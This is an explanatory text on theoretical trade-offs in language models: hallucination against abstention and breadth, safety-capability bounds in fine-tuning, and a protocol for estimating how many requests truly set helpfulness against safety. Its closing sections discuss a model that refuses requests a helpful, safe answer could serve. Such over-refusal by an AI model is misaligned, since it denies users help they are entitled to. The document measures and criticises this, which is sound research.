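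Letting the model abstain is the most useful way to avoid the conflict. A model that replies "I don't know" when asked for an unfamiliar birthday makes no false statement. It would still count as miscalibrated in the sense of the proof, because abstentions are far more common in its answers than in its training text. But its confidence in the answers it gives can match their accuracy, which is the kind of calibration users need. A milder conflict remains between avoiding errors and answering every question.

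*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the theory to models that respond to prompts, including those that reason or search for information. It shows that the usual training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none. This limit applies only to models trained towards those objectives, so it no longer holds if a developer rewards the model for abstaining.

Other proofs concern the conflict between avoiding hallucination and achieving breadth, the ability to produce the full range of valid statements. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) observes that either goal is trivial alone, since a generator can achieve full breadth by producing every possible string, or avoid hallucination by repeating its training examples.

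In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether a generator can avoid invalid strings and still produce the full range of valid ones. They assumed that the true language is one of a known, possibly infinite collection, and that the generator sees more and more valid examples but never an invalid one. They proved that, for most such collections, a large class of generators, including those that predict the next token, can't eventually produce all the unseen valid strings and nothing else.

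Suppose, for example, that the valid strings are either all the whole numbers or all except one unknown number. If a generator's training examples include many numbers but not 1,001, they don't show whether 1,001 is invalid or just hasn't appeared yet. A generator that includes 1,001 may hallucinate, and one that leaves it out may lose breadth. Some number will always be missing, however many examples are added.

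Kalavasis and colleagues proved that generators can achieve both goals for any countable collection if they are also given examples marked invalid. Human feedback supplies similar examples when people mark answers as wrong, so the impossibility result may not apply to a model after that stage of training.

Newer results show that the conflict also depends on how much of each trait one demands. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a collection in which allowing any amount of hallucination brings no extra breadth. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) shows that generators required to produce the most important strings promptly can't avoid hallucination completely, but can make it very rare. All of these proofs concern abstract collections of strings, and nobody has shown that the facts people ask chatbots about form one of the difficult collections.

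### Keeping a model safe during fine-tuning

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, studied a developer who fine-tunes a safe model for a new task. In the first of their two strategies, the developer trains on task data and safety data together, multiplying the safety loss by a weight λ. The loss of capability compared with an ideal model for the task is at most

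λ × Σ D(x) × KL(x),

where the sum covers only the prompts x that appear in both datasets. D(x) is how often x appears in the safety data, and KL(x) is the KL divergence between the safety answers and the task answers to it.

This is an upper bound, so it limits how much capability the model can lose but doesn't prove that it must lose any. If the two datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero and the model loses no capability. The proof assumes that the model can learn the right answer to each prompt separately and that training finds the best solution. If a real model gets worse at a task that shares no prompts with its safety data, the cause must be something the theory leaves out, such as limited capacity or the way refusals generalise to other prompts.

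Suppose instead that a prompt appears equally often in both datasets, and that its answers always comply in the task data and always refuse in the safety data. With λ = 1, the best the model can do is comply half the time and refuse the other half. Chen and colleagues' bound is least useful here, because the KL divergence grows without limit as the two sets of answers become completely different. A developer can avoid the conflict by rewriting the answers so that both datasets agree, or by adding context that makes the prompts different.

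The experiments are only indirect evidence about safety. The "safety" dataset was Orca, a general set of instructions with answers by GPT-4, so Chen and colleagues measured how well a model kept its earlier training rather than whether it refused harmful requests. Capability suffered least when the new task was editing code, which they attribute to the task's small overlap with Orca's prompts.

Their second strategy keeps the weights close to those of the safe model. The theorems about it also give upper bounds, and in the experiments it limited capability more than the first strategy did. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, a version of low-rank adapters meant to preserve safety. It made two Llama models safer but less capable on all four of their datasets. But when they trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, SafeLoRA made it both less accurate and less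 safe. A trade-off in one model family is therefore poor evidence of a general limit.

### Conflicts inside a single request

Two traits conflict on a request if no answer satisfies both. Sometimes this follows from how the investigator defines the traits. For example, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on a request for malware if only working malware counts as helpful and providing it counts as harmful. If explaining how to defend against the malware also counts as helpful, the conflict no longer follows from the definitions.

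A conflict can also arise when different people send the same words, such as a student and a poisoner who ask the same chemistry question. If a model gives a full answer 70% of the time, it helps 70% of the students and 70% of the poisoners, and better training can't separate the two groups. Evidence about who is asking could separate them, and a partial answer could help the students without helping the poisoners.

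For most requests there is no such proof, but an investigator can estimate how often conflicts occur by trying to write an answer that satisfies both traits:

1. Draw a random sample of requests from the model's real use, and set the minimum score for each trait in advance.
2. Have several people and strong models write answers that aim to meet both minimums, revising them after feedback.
3. Have new raters, who don't know who wrote the answers, score the best answer to each request.
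4. For requests where every attempt fails, have the same writers aim for each trait alone. If nobody can write a helpful answer even when ignoring safety, the request is too hard, and the failure is not evidence of a conflict.

The new raters in the third step matter because the more attempts there are, the more likely it is that a bad answer passes by luck. If raters wrongly pass 2% of bad answers, the chance that at least one of 20 bad answers passes is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If the second set of raters makes independent mistakes at the same rate, the chance that any of the 20 passes both rounds falls below 1%.

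Suppose the writers succeed on 340 of 400 requests. Of the other 60, 20 are too hard and 40, or 10% of the sample, look like conflicts. The 95% interval for that share runs from about 7% to 13%. The 10% is probably an overestimate, because a better writer might still solve some of the 40. The investigator should report how many of them each new round of writers solves. If the number of apparent conflicts stops falling, even with new writers who take different approaches, the estimate is more convincing. It is also stronger evidence than the ceiling test described earlier, which sampled answers from only one model.

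The investigator may be able to prove that some of the 40 are real conflicts, as with the malware request. If v is the share of requests with such a proof, then every model must satisfy

share of helpful answers + share of safe answers ≤ 2 − v,

because each of those requests can add to only one of the two shares. If v is 4%, for example, a model that is safe on every request can be helpful on at most 96% of them.

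The written answers give a lower bound on how safe and helpful a model could be. Suppose the current model is safe on 97% of the 400 requests and helpful on 60%. A model that gave the written answers to the 340 solved requests and safely declined the other 60 would be safe on all 400 and helpful on 85%. The current model is therefore not on the front for these requests, and most of its unhelpful answers are avoidable.

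Still, perhaps no training method could teach a model to write such answers to new requests. The investigator can test this by training a model on the written answers to half of the requests and measuring both traits on the other half.
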